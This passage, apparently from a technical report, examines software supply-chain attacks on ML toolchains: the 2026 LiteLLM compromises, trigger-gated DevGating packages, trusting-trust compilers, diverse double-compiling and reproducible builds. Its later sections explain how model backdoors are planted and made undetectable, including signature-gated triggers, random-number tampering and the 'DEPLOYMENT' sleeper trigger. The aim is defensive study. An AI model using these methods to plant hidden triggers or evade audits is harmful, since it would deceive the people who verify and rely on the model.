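The March attack began with Trivy, the vulnerability scanner whose maker had failed to revoke all its stolen credentials at once. In *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) trace the original breach to a GitHub Actions job that ran code from proposed changes with access to Trivy's secrets. According to Boost Security Labs' *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the attackers used one of Trivy's service accounts on 19 March to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. They also moved 75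 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build jobs, to malicious code. A tag is a label that a repository's owner can move to different code, so projects that specified an old version by its tag received the malicious one.

LiteLLM's build pipeline ran Trivy to check LiteLLM for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who head the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that the pipeline did not fix which version of Trivy it used. All the steps shared one environment on CircleCI, a build service, and the malicious Trivy could read the long-lived credentials for publishing releases that were stored there. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen PyPI token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 without going through the pipeline.

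LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) at first suggested that someone had compromised a maintainer's PyPI account. This is compatible with the later explanation, since the token carried publishing rights. However, LiteLLM and Wiz differ by about two hours on when the exposure began, though they roughly agree on when it ended. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, while Wiz's *litellm supply chain attack* (2026) puts publication at about 8:30 and quarantine at 11:25. PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine.

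The number of downloads favours the longer period. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and estimates that people normally installed LiteLLM, in all its versions, about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate,

40 minutes × 1,700 = 68,000, but 152 minutes × 1,700 = 258,400.

For 119,000 downloads to fit into 40 minutes, the download rate would have had to rise by three-quarters and every user would have had to take a malicious version. Over 152 minutes, the same number of downloads is 46 per cent of normal traffic, which fits PyPI's conclusion that 40 to 50 per cent of installations took whatever version was newest. The difference matters because someone who installed LiteLLM at nine that morning was safe according to LiteLLM's times but not according to Wiz's.

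A bug exposed the attack, as one had at PWB. Version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM included a startup file that ran whenever Python started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the malware launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until one user's computer ran out of memory. That user investigated and published what he found.

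ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was only in the packages on PyPI, so reading LiteLLM's source would not have revealed it. Neither malicious version had a matching release on GitHub, which Willison (2026) considers a useful warning sign after seeing the same pattern in an attack on Axios, a JavaScript library. People who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected because it pinned its dependencies.

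LiteLLM then audited 20 earlier releases on PyPI and 20 Docker images. It hashed each one, searched it for known signs of the malware and compared its contents with the source on GitHub. Only the comparison connects a package to its source. This is fairly easy for Python packages, which are mostly readable source files, but a compiled program would first need a reproducible build.

The number of victims is an estimate. In August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. Another firm, CloudSEK, estimated that close to 2,500 organisations were exposed. The security software company Corgea (2026) describes the figure as part of a "reconstructed exposure set". The analysts worked backwards from the stolen data, and the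 presence of a company's domain there does not prove that anyone later broke into the company.

### A signed release from the wrong repository

After March, Dholakia and Jaff wanted users to be able to verify that a release came from LiteLLM even if someone had stolen its publishing credentials. The project adopted Trusted Publishers and began signing its Docker images with Cosign. LiteLLM (2026) also announced that it was adding SLSA provenance, hoping to give users confidence that its releases were safe. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, only an account tied to one office laptop could publish.

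On 21 October, LiteLLM's own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026). The company first said that an intruder had taken GitHub tokens from the logs of an internal LiteLLM server, probably after exploiting a software flaw. It later said some of its early beliefs were wrong.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the corrected account. In May somebody put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an experimental LiteLLM service. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter the service and extract a GitHub token belonging to the organisation's owner. With the owner's access, the attacker ran build jobs that stole similar tokens from two other engineers.

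The release then went as follows:

1. With the owner's token, the attacker switched off the protection on the release code and changed the pipeline to fetch its source from a different repository.
2. The attacker started the release and approved it with a second engineer's token.
3. The pipeline built the malicious packages, signed them and published them.
4. The attacker used the third account to delete the pipeline's logs.

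The genuine repository is `BerriAI/litellm`, but the pipeline fetched its source from `Berri-AI/litellm`. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the Docker image listed this second repository. The records were accurate, so a program given the expected name could have rejected the release at once. A person skimming them could easily have missed the hyphen. A provenance check therefore needs to verify that a build service signed the attestation and compare what the attestation records with what the user expects.

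A more careful attacker might have avoided leaving this clue. Someone with the owner's access could probably have put the malicious source in a branch of the real repository, and the record would then have shown the right name. To catch that, a user would have had to compare the exact source version with the one the project had officially released, which was clean. PyPI's own test checks whether a release came from the usual build job. It would have caught the March packages if LiteLLM had been using attestations then, but it would not have caught the October packages, because the usual job published them.

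This makes LiteLLM 1.107.0 the closest example here of a malicious package with valid provenance. The malicious elementary-data release in April was similar. The attacker got one of the project's own jobs to publish it, so an attestation from that job would also have been genuine.

The approval step failed for a different reason. Earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could release a version together. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes its explanation that this was for a "temporary push for more frequent releases". The safety of a two-person rule depends on how hard it is to obtain the second token after the first:

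*P*(both) = *P*(first) × *P*(second, given the first).

Suppose, for illustration, that a thief has a one in 100 chance of stealing each of two tokens. The chance of stealing both is one in 10,000 if the thefts are independent, but close to one in 100 if the first token makes the second easy to steal. The attacker defeated several controls at LiteLLM that were not very independent, although LiteLLM called them independent on the day of the attack. The owner's token both removed the protection on the code and led to the other engineers' tokens.

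LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and has since moved to "keyless" signing, which ties each signature to the identity of the build job, so there is no long-lived key to steal. Keyless signing would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker did not need to steal a key when the real pipeline would sign the malicious version.

### Packages that do nothing when tested alone

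In both LiteLLM attacks, an attacker impersonated an honest publisher. When the publisher is the attacker, hashes, signatures and attestations are much less useful, and a tester has to judge the package by its contents and behaviour.

On 2 December 2026 the security firm Island described a campaign of this kind, which it calls DevGating. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the campaign had run since 25 September in four waves totalling eight packages. The packages were working Python tools, including a mail parser. Each wave split the malicious code between two packages from different accounts, so anyone reviewing only one package would not see the whole attack.

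The attackers also encrypted the payload with a key that was the name of a Python module a real project would probably have loaded already. When a scanner imported the package by itself, that module was absent, so the package could not decrypt the payload and did nothing suspicious. The module acted as a trigger, like the particular GPU or compiler that activated some of the backdoored models.

A tester who understood the scheme could try the names of popular modules. Even a million candidates would be only about 20 bits of entropy, roughly the same as ImpNet's text trigger. But the tester would first have to realise there was something to decrypt. Island's more practical advice is to test packages with common libraries already loaded, and to review a new package together with its dependencies.

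Once activated, the code added a Python startup file that remained after the user uninstalled the package. One wave delivered a program that gave the attackers remote control, while the latest payload was a harmless placeholder that they could replace at any time. Each package had at most a few hundred downloads by mid-November, and Island did not know whether the newest pair had activated on anyone's machine. The campaign is therefore better evidence of the limits of testing than of damage. The packages were still on PyPI the day Island published its findings.

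### Which attacks would the checks have stopped?

PyPI also recommends a dependency cooldown, in which the user tells the installer to ignore recent versions, for example any published in the last three days. This proves nothing about a package, but it gives other people time to find malware in it. Security companies spotted LiteLLM 1.107.0 within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), yet it stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half and had about 49,000 downloads by Wiz's count. Anyone who had waited a day would have avoided it. Cooldowns also delay urgent security fixes, unless the user makes an exception for them.

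The table applies four checks to the main incidents described so far. The checks are pinning the hash of an earlier, clean version, waiting three days before installing anything new, requiring a signature from the project's usual key, and comparing the provenance with the expected source and build process. Several of the projects offered no signatures or attestations at the time, so the last two columns describe what those checks could have done if they had been available.

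| Incident | Pinned hash | Three-day wait | Signature | Provenance check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | Yes | Only for the first three days | Yes | Yes |
| PyTorch build server, 2023 (demonstration) | Yes | Unknown | No, if the server signed releases | Probably not |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | No | Not reliably | No | No |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Yes, if it fixed the exact source version | Not for old tags moved to new code | Unknown | Unknown |
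| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the key was outside the shared pipeline | Yes |
| elementary-data, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| PyTorch Lightning, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Azure Durable Functions, May 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Probably | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it compared the repository names |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
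| DevGating, September to December 2026 | No | No | No | No |

Pinned hashes do best in the table because they reject every new file, good or bad. A team that never updated would be safe from all the attacks on existing packages, but it would also keep every old vulnerability. A team that does update has to pin a new hash and needs some other reason to believe the new version is safe. Pinned hashes don't help against DevGating or the malicious models, because there was no earlier, clean version to pin.

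Users may have become a little more careful since March. Help Net Security cites an estimate of about 23 million LiteLLM downloads a week in October, or 2,280 a minute. At that rate, 49,000 downloads would be about a fifth of the normal traffic for the time the malicious version was on PyPI, compared with nearly half in March. The two counts come from different sources, so the drop may not be real.

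### Checking the checker

All these checks rely on software, and the attacker may control that too. Someone who wants the hash of a compiler runs a hashing program, usually on the same machine. If an attacker has altered the hashing program, two rules are enough to hide the compiler:

```
if the file is the altered compiler:  print the clean compiler's hash
otherwise:                            calculate the hash honestly
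```

The user could check the hashing program by taking its hash, but that requires another hashing program, which also needs checking. Checking the program that verifies signatures, the operating system that reads the file from disk, or the disk's firmware has the same problem. The Equation Group's disk firmware, for example, could return a clean copy of itself. The user eventually has to rely on a tool that nobody has checked.

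The LiteLLM attacks show simpler ways checking can go wrong. LiteLLM lost its publishing token by running Trivy, a security scanner. In October, as in the later agent-framework attack, users who ran pip to look for the malicious version triggered the malware. LiteLLM warned that a machine could still be infected even if the malware's files were not found. None of the published analyses describes malware that falsified a hash.

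Copying the file to a second computer and hashing it there defeats the simplest version of the attack, since the attacker would have to compromise both machines. That is easier if both run software from the same supplier. Even a correct match would confirm only that the user has exactly what the supplier published.

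## Can one untrusted toolchain be checked with another?

A user who has the exact binary the supplier published still doesn't know whether it matches the supplier's source code. Rebuilding a compiler with itself cannot show whether it does, because a clean compiler and Thompson's backdoored one both reproduce themselves. A check using a second compiler that doesn't share the first one's lineage can show this, even if nobody has shown that the second compiler is completely trustworthy.

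### Compiling the compiler twice

Henry Spencer suggested the method in a short posting in 1998. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, named it, worked out when it is valid and tried it on real compilers. The tester needs the suspect compiler binary *A*, its source *s*, and an unrelated compiler *T* that can compile *s*. With *C*(*s*, *b*) again standing for the binary that *b* produces from *s*, the test has three steps:

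1. Compile *s* with *T*, which gives *B* = *C*(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *B*, which gives *D* = *C*(*s*, *B*).
3. Compare *D* with *A* bit for bit.

*B* will almost certainly differ from *A*, because *T* chooses its own machine instructions and may even produce code for another kind of processor. But *B* and a clean *A* are builds of the same program, so they should behave the same way when run. Wheeler compares them to the binaries that two compilers produce from a C program that prints the result of 2 + 2. The binaries differ, but both print 4. Likewise, *B* and a clean *A* are both compilers, so they should produce the same binary from *s*.

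The table follows the test with a clean compiler *g* and an infected compiler *e*.

| Step | *A* is clean (*A* = *g*) | *A* is infected (*A* = *e*) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile *s* with *A* itself | *C*(*s*, *g*) = *g*, which matches *A* | *C*(*s*, *e*) = *e*, which also matches *A* |
| Compile *s* with *T* | *B*, which differs from *g* but does the same job | The same *B* |
| Compile *s* with *B* | *D* = *g*, which matches *A* | *D* = *g*, which does not match *A* |

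Thompson's two extra rules were in *e* but not in *s* or *T*, so *B* cannot acquire them. With a second compiler that accepted the same early dialect of C, this test would have exposed Thompson's compiler by its size alone, since it was about a fifth larger than the clean one.

Many suppliers build a compiler with an older version or a different compiler, which Wheeler calls its parent. In that case, the tester uses *T* to compile the parent's source, then uses the result to compile *s*. The rest of the test is the same.

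*David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* includes a claimed case in which the method would have helped. The programmer Mike Stute recalls that a former graduate student had altered a compiler to put a backdoor in the login program and to reinsert the alteration whenever anyone recompiled the compiler. Stute's colleagues recompiled it from source, and the problem came back. If the story is true, it is a trusting-trust attack on unwitting victims, but Wheeler gives no evidence beyond Stute's account.

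### What the second compiler must be like

Wheeler wrote his assumptions in formal logic and used a theorem prover to check that his conclusions follow from them. *T* must implement the programming language as *s* requires, including any non-standard features. The compiler under test must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, though *T* need not be. The programs that fetch the source, run the test and compare the files must not contain anything that would change the result.

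*T* does not have to be wholly clean. If it adds a backdoor to every web browser it compiles but leaves *s* alone, the test still works. If it tampers with *s*, *D* will normally differ from *A* and the tester will notice. To pass off an infected *A*, the attacker needs *T* to cause exactly the same infection in *D*.

This gives the defender an unusual advantage, because the defender can choose *T* after the attack, repeat the test with several compilers, or write a slow, simple compiler in private. The attacker would have to infect every compiler the defender might choose and keep the infections consistent. How hard this is depends on whether the compilers are independent.

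An attacker who controls the operating system has an easier option, which is to run the infected compiler but return a clean copy whenever another program reads the file. To counter this, Wheeler proposes shutting the machine down and reading its disk from another system.

### Wheeler's trials

Wheeler first tested tcc, a small C compiler, with GCC as the second compiler. The binaries differed because of two accidental faults in tcc. It stored one type of number in 12 bytes but filled in only 10, so the other two held whatever was already there. It also mishandled a conversion in its own source, so a tcc built by GCC wrote shorter instructions than one built by tcc. After Wheeler worked around both faults, the binaries were identical.

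His second trial used two Lisp compilers that another researcher, Goerigk, had written, one correct and one malicious. Both compiled an ordinary factorial program the same way, and each reproduced itself from the correct source. But when the malicious one compiled a small login program, it changed the program's message. Diverse double-compiling reproduced the correct compiler exactly and gave a mismatch for the malicious one. The differences revealed the purpose of the attack because they included code that looked for the login program.

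The largest trial tested GCC's C compiler, with Intel's compiler as *T*. Wheeler could not test the GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, because Fedora had not kept enough information to recreate it exactly, so he built his own copy. He chose GCC 3.0.4 partly because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions. The first comparison failed again, because GCC's build process was supposed to recompile everything in each round but skipped one library. This left code from two different compilers in the finished compiler. After Wheeler corrected the problem, the results matched bit for bit.

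The GCC trial shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it did not verify a copy that people were using. Wheeler also excluded the assembler, the linker (which joins compiled pieces into one program), the standard C library and the operating system from the test. All three trials used software that he could modify, and he had to modify some of it. A mismatch shows that one of the assumptions was false, but finding which one may take a lot of work.

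### What a match leaves open

A match shows that *A* implements *s*, so a person can judge *A* by reading *s*. If *s* contains a backdoor, *A* and *D* will both contain it and will still match. In 2016 users discovered that programs compiled with a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio contained calls, added by the compiler, that collected usage data. Wheeler cites this as an example of what his test would not usually detect, because a supplier's own source may contain unwelcome features.

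An attacker can also put malicious code in a compiler's source for just one release. Suppose version 1 passes the test. The attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of version 2 and removes it from the source of version 3. If the supplier builds version 3 with version 2, the backdoor will survive, and reading the sources of versions 1 and 3 will not reveal it because both are clean. Testing every release with an unrelated compiler prevents this.

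Verified compilers address a different problem, which is whether the code they generate behaves as the source requires. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output does. However, another compiler builds CompCert, so the proof alone does not rule out an infected binary. CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family (unrelated to machine learning), was compiled with itself inside a theorem prover, so its proof also covers the binary. Neither compiler accepts C++, the language of PyTorch's core.

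### Starting from 357 bytes

Bootstrapping means building a system's first tools, which then build the rest. A team can build a new compiler from a seed, a starting program small enough to read, instead of testing an existing compiler binary. Linux distributions have traditionally started from a compiler, a shell and other ready-made tools. According to Guix, which develops a package manager and a Linux distribution, these tools came to about 250 megabytes and were nearly impossible to audit.

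Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) announced a package graph of more than 22,000 nodes that starts from hex0, a 357-byte program. Hex0 converts pairs of hexadecimal digits into bytes and skips comments. Its source is a commented list of its own bytes, so someone who knows the processor's instructions can check them one by one. Guix therefore treats the binary as source.

Hex0 builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds another, until the chain reaches M2-Planet, a compiler for a simple form of C. M2-Planet builds GNU Mes, which contains a fuller C compiler, and Mes builds tcc. Tcc builds a very old version of GCC, which is used to build newer ones. Every program in the chain has source code that people can read, although reading all of it would be an enormous job.

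Guix's developers acknowledged several gaps in 2023. The build still needed a prebuilt copy of Guile, a programming-language interpreter, to run its first steps. That copy was about 25 megabytes, more than 70,000 times the size of the seed. The chain worked only on x86 processors, and the developers had not yet dealt with the Linux kernel, which must be running before hex0 can start.

They also complained that new software keeps making the job harder. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8 in 2013, and building the GNU C library has required Python since 2018.

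The Reproducible Builds project (2026) reports that a bachelor's thesis ported the Guix bootstrap to NixOS, another Linux distribution. In *Please review the draft for January's report*, the Debian developer Levsen (2026) welcomed the news and hoped that Debian would "eventually" have a similar bootstrap.

The two methods can also support each other. Developers built the C compiler in Mes on Guix, Nix and Debian, using three major versions of GCC, and got the same binary each time. They later repeated this with tcc. Wheeler believes this was the first public use of diverse double-compiling apart from his own. He thinks it adds only limited confidence, because most of the builds used GCC and all the systems shared components such as the Linux kernel.

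### Reproducible builds in 2026

Both methods depend on reproducible builds, because otherwise a tester has to investigate every harmless difference, such as a date, to rule out an attack.

Reproducible builds alone also catch simpler attacks. In 2015 attackers persuaded app developers to use a counterfeit copy of Xcode, Apple's programming software, which by one estimate added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps. The developers' source code was clean, but somebody who rebuilt one of those apps with the genuine Xcode could have found the extra code if the build was reproducible.

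Debian, one of the largest Linux distributions, made reproducibility a requirement in May 2026. Gevers (2026) writes in *bits from the release team* that Debian now keeps new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes its next release, if nobody can reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

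Debian previously relied on a stress test that built each package twice under deliberately different conditions. It now takes the record of how it built the published package, recreates those conditions as closely as possible and compares the result with the file that users receive. This check is more useful, but the records can be ambiguous. They identify each build tool mainly by name, version and processor type, and Reproducible Builds notes that different files occasionally share all three.

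Conda-forge, a package collection popular with Python data scientists, puts a complete list of the build environment inside each package and rebuilds packages to see whether they match. Many machine-learning teams use Docker images to preserve a working set of software, but rebuilding an image may not reproduce it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, describes rebuilding images from 5,298 Docker builds on GitHub.

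### Rebuilding PyTorch and its compilers

Debian's CPU build of PyTorch is close to reproducible. Version 2.6.0 passed Reproducible Builds' stress test in March 2025, but version 2.12.0 needed two fixes the next year. One compiler setting put a random identifier into the debugging data, which made PyTorch's main library differ between builds (Debian, 2026). The maintainers removed the setting on 30 May and fixed the order of some graphics files two days later.

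Version 2.12.1 then entered Debian's testing collection. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that the version builds reproducibly, because Debian allows exceptions and its rule for existing packages applies only to those whose reproducibility gets worse.

A framework can also be reproducible while one of its dependencies is not. The Guix contributor zimoun rebuilt PyTorch 1.9.0 and got an identical result, but NNPACK, a library of neural-network operations that PyTorch used, came out different.

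PyTorch doesn't compile itself, so it doesn't need its own double compilation. A team could obtain a trustworthy C++ compiler, through Wheeler's test or a bootstrap, and then use it to build PyTorch. Every step is possible in principle for a version that runs on ordinary processors, but successfully checking Debian's package wouldn't verify the different binary that most users install from PyPI. Debian packages the CUDA version for NVIDIA GPUs separately, and building it still requires NVIDIA's closed tools and libraries.

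A similar approach could expose a compiler like the one in the ImpNet experiment. A tester would build TVM's source with GCC and again with an unrelated C++ compiler such as Clang. The two copies of TVM would be different binaries, but they should compile the same model into the same program. If a supplier's copy of TVM added a detector to the model, its output would differ from theirs.

The tester would first have to fix TVM's tuning choices, because TVM can try several versions of an operation and keep the fastest, and small timing differences may change which one it keeps. The test could not compare TVM's output with that of another ML compiler, such as XLA, because different compilers can't be expected to produce the same program. It would also miss a model prepared for DcL-BD, because every honest copy of the compiler activates the model's backdoor.

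### A second assembler for NVIDIA chips

Outsiders cannot use Wheeler's method to test NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, because they do not have its source. NVIDIA could run the test itself or let a third party run it in confidence, as Wheeler suggests for suppliers that will not publish the information testers need.

However, Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, contains an independent compiler called NAK that produces machine code for NVIDIA GPUs without using ptxas. NAK mainly compiles programs for Vulkan, a standard interface for graphics and general computing, and cannot directly replace NVIDIA's compiler for CUDA programs. But tinygrad, a small open-source machine-learning framework, can use NAK to generate code for NVIDIA chips.

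NAK can replace ptxas for some programs, but it cannot be used to verify ptxas, because the two compilers generate different instructions and a bit-for-bit comparison of their output would always fail. NAK also does not address the GSP firmware or closed libraries such as cuBLAS, which ship as machine code.

In principle, someone could apply diverse double-compiling to the chip itself, but Wheeler sees two obstacles. Chip designers buy parts of their designs from other companies, whose contracts often forbid them to examine those parts. The technique also requires checking whether two chips are equal, which is much harder than comparing two files. Researchers in Switzerland and the United States have developed an X-ray method that might eventually let designers compare a finished chip with its design without destroying the chip.

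### Repeating a training step on another chip

An outsider who cannot inspect a toolchain's closed layers can still compare its results with another toolchain's. A team might run one training step on an NVIDIA GPU and repeat it on an AMD GPU or a Google TPU, with the same weights, data and random numbers. The second chip would use a different assembler, driver and firmware, so a compromise in NVIDIA's would probably not affect both results.

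The results will agree only approximately. The chips add numbers in different orders, and rounding makes the order matter. Their software may calculate functions such as exponentials slightly differently. Most of the arithmetic in a large model takes place in special matrix units, which also round sums internally in ways that differ between vendors.

The team therefore has to accept any difference below some tolerance, which leaves room for an attacker. Suppose the checker starts each step from the last accepted weights and allows every weight to differ by up to *τ*. If honest rounding errors are about that size and equally likely to go up or down, they partly cancel, and after *n* steps they typically add up to about √*n* × *τ*. An attacker can push a weight in the same direction every time and move it by *n* × *τ*. With the invented figures *τ* = 0.000001 and *n* = 10,000,

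√*n* × *τ* = 0.0001, but *n* × *τ* = 0.01.

An attacker could double a weight of 0.01 in this way without failing the check at any step, though later training might undo some of the change. The checker could also add up the differences and look for a steady drift, but uncompromised chips may drift slightly too. Repeating the whole run independently would stop an attacker from influencing the check, but small differences that no attacker caused can grow during training until the two sets of weights are no longer close enough to compare.

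Attackers can exploit tolerances in practice. In proof-of-learning, a trainer keeps a record of the training run and a checker repeats some of the steps. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker could forge a record that passed the check without doing the training it described.

### What identical results cost

Software can remove the need for a tolerance by fixing the order of every calculation. In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which dealt with the simpler case of running a finished model. They gave a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed because the number of requests a server handles together varies, and the software splits its sums differently depending on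 that number.

He and colleagues rewrote the main operations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the number of requests. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the work took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first reproducible version and 42 seconds with an improved one, 62 per cent longer than with the ordinary software. Later that month the developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for theirs.

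With these methods, a second team can check a company's answers exactly if it has the same type of GPU and the same software. But then both teams are using the same assembler and firmware, and if those are compromised, both teams will get the same wrong answer. Rebuilding *s* with *e* has the same weakness.

Checking a training run on different hardware is harder. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh had the trainer calculate with extra digits, round the results, and record the direction of rounding in close cases, so that an auditor with another type of GPU could round the same way. They reproduced the training of ResNet-50 and GPT-2 exactly across three types of GPU, all made by NVIDIA.

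Verde, a system from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of operations instead. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a client who gives the same training job to several suppliers. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step at which they disagree, then the first differing operation within that step, and recalculates only that operation. If each comparison halves the range, 20 comparisons can search a million steps. The client gets the right result as long as at least one supplier is honest, but a compromise that all the suppliers share would go unnoticed.

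The search works only if honest suppliers get identical results. Verde's library of reproducible operators, RepOps, is designed to ensure this on different hardware. *RepDL* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a library with a similar aim that also requires functions such as exponentials to return correctly rounded values.

This approach can work between vendors because most modern chips follow a common standard for basic operations such as adding two 32-bit numbers. The standard does not cover the order in which the chips' matrix units add numbers, and software cannot change that order. To get identical floating-point results from an NVIDIA and an AMD chip, a team would probably have to avoid those units or imitate one vendor's rounding in software, and either would make training a large model far slower. No one seems to have published a large language model training run that matched bit for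 bit on two vendors' chips.

Integer arithmetic avoids part of the problem because sums of integers come out the same in any order, provided the total doesn't overflow. Two vendors' chips can therefore produce identical results for the matrix multiplications in a model that stores its weights and activations as 8-bit integers. Such models still use floating point for some intermediate steps, and developers usually train in floating point, so integer arithmetic helps more with checking a finished model's outputs than with checking its training.

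## Can the finished model be tested instead of the tools that made it?

Checking a toolchain layer by layer is slow, and outsiders cannot check the closed layers at all. Testing the finished model seems to avoid this problem. If the model gives good answers, its buyer may not care which compiler or data loader helped make it.

Testing gives a good estimate of how a model performs on ordinary inputs. Suppose a tester draws *n* inputs at random from those the model will receive in use, and the model gets them all right. If its true error rate were *p*, this would happen with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. After 100,000 correct answers, the tester can be fairly confident that the model makes fewer than three errors in 100,000.

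A backdoor hardly affects this rate because its trigger almost never occurs by chance. A model that fails every time the trigger appears can still make no errors in testing. The tester has to find the trigger or some other sign of the backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

Searching for a backdoor's trigger takes longer the more entropy the trigger has. At an illustrative rate of 1,000 patterns a second, a computer could try the roughly 4.8 million possible versions of ImpNet's text trigger in about 80 minutes. This search is useful only if the tester knows the trigger's style and can recognise a wrong answer. Wrong answers are easy to recognise from a filter for harmful text, which should never pass a threat, but much harder to recognise from a model that writes essays.

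ImpNet's 300-bit image trigger has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, too many to test exhaustively. A machine that tried 10¹⁸ of them every second for the age of the universe would test fewer than 10³⁶. A mathematical proof covering all inputs would avoid the search, but Childress and colleagues report that automated provers stall on models with billions of parameters.

Triggers a model has learned from examples are easier to find, because the model usually responds to similar inputs too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to respond to "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, which might also respond to "DEPLO". In some models, a single token of the trigger was enough to activate the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also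 produce the harmful behaviour, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

Searching for a trigger can take far fewer tests if part of the trigger works alone. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, but 100,000 tests are enough to find any single token that works by itself. This doesn't help with ImpNet, because its detector is an exact rule and a nearly correct pattern has no effect.

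### What "undetectable" means

Some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it work out how to change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it.

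A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. "Efficient" rules out brute-force searches that would take impractically long. The weaker form, black-box undetectability, applies to a tester who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. The stronger form, white-box undetectability, applies even to a tester who has the architecture and all the weights.

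The black-box construction works on any model and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but nobody can forge without the matching secret key. The attacker treats each input as a message *m* followed by some unimportant digits *z*, and adds a signature check to the model:

```
if z is a valid signature of m:  give the attacker's answer
otherwise:                       give the model's own answer
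```

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs *m* and replaces *z* with the signature. A tester who found even one input on which the altered and original models disagreed would have forged a signature. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A tester who has the weights might notice the signature check, since the researchers made no attempt to hide it. The tester would then know that the model had a backdoor but still could not activate it. Watching the attacker use the backdoor would not help, because a signature for one message does not work for another.

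### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The white-box construction is more surprising but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed while training adjusts only the second. In the main version, the model's answer is the sign (plus or minus) of

*w*₁ cos(2π(*g*₁·*x* + *b*₁)) + … + *w*ₘ cos(2π(*g*ₘ·*x* + *b*ₘ)),

where *x* is the input, the *g*s and *b*s are random and the *w*s come from training. In outline, the attacker chooses a secret *k* and draws the *g*s so that every *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding *k* to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

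cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·(*x* + *k*) + *b*ᵢ)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)).

Every term changes sign, so the answer does too, regardless of the training data. Telling these *g*s from random numbers generated without a backdoor is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

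The attacker runs the correct training code on the correct data and tampers only with the random-number generator. An auditor who verified everything in the training except the random numbers would approve the backdoored model. This attack is relevant to toolchains because the generator often comes from a dependency such as NumPy.

The construction has weaknesses, however. Anyone who sees an input with and without the key can subtract one from the other to get *k*. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also point out that someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the attacker's do, so the key gives its owner no special power.

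### Do the theorems cover current models?

Developers train all the layers of a large language model, so the 2022 white-box construction does not apply to it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to some language models using obfuscation, a cryptographic way of hiding how a program works. Bogdanov and colleagues say that this method is far from practical and that it requires even models without a backdoor to contain obfuscated programs.

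Their own construction works in networks of any depth. The attacker plants a secret *z* such that the model gives almost the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, although the two inputs are quite different. In a small experiment with pictures of ankle boots, the model's output for a picture was much closer to its output for the altered version than to its output for a different boot. The attacker cannot use this method to make the model produce an arbitrary output.

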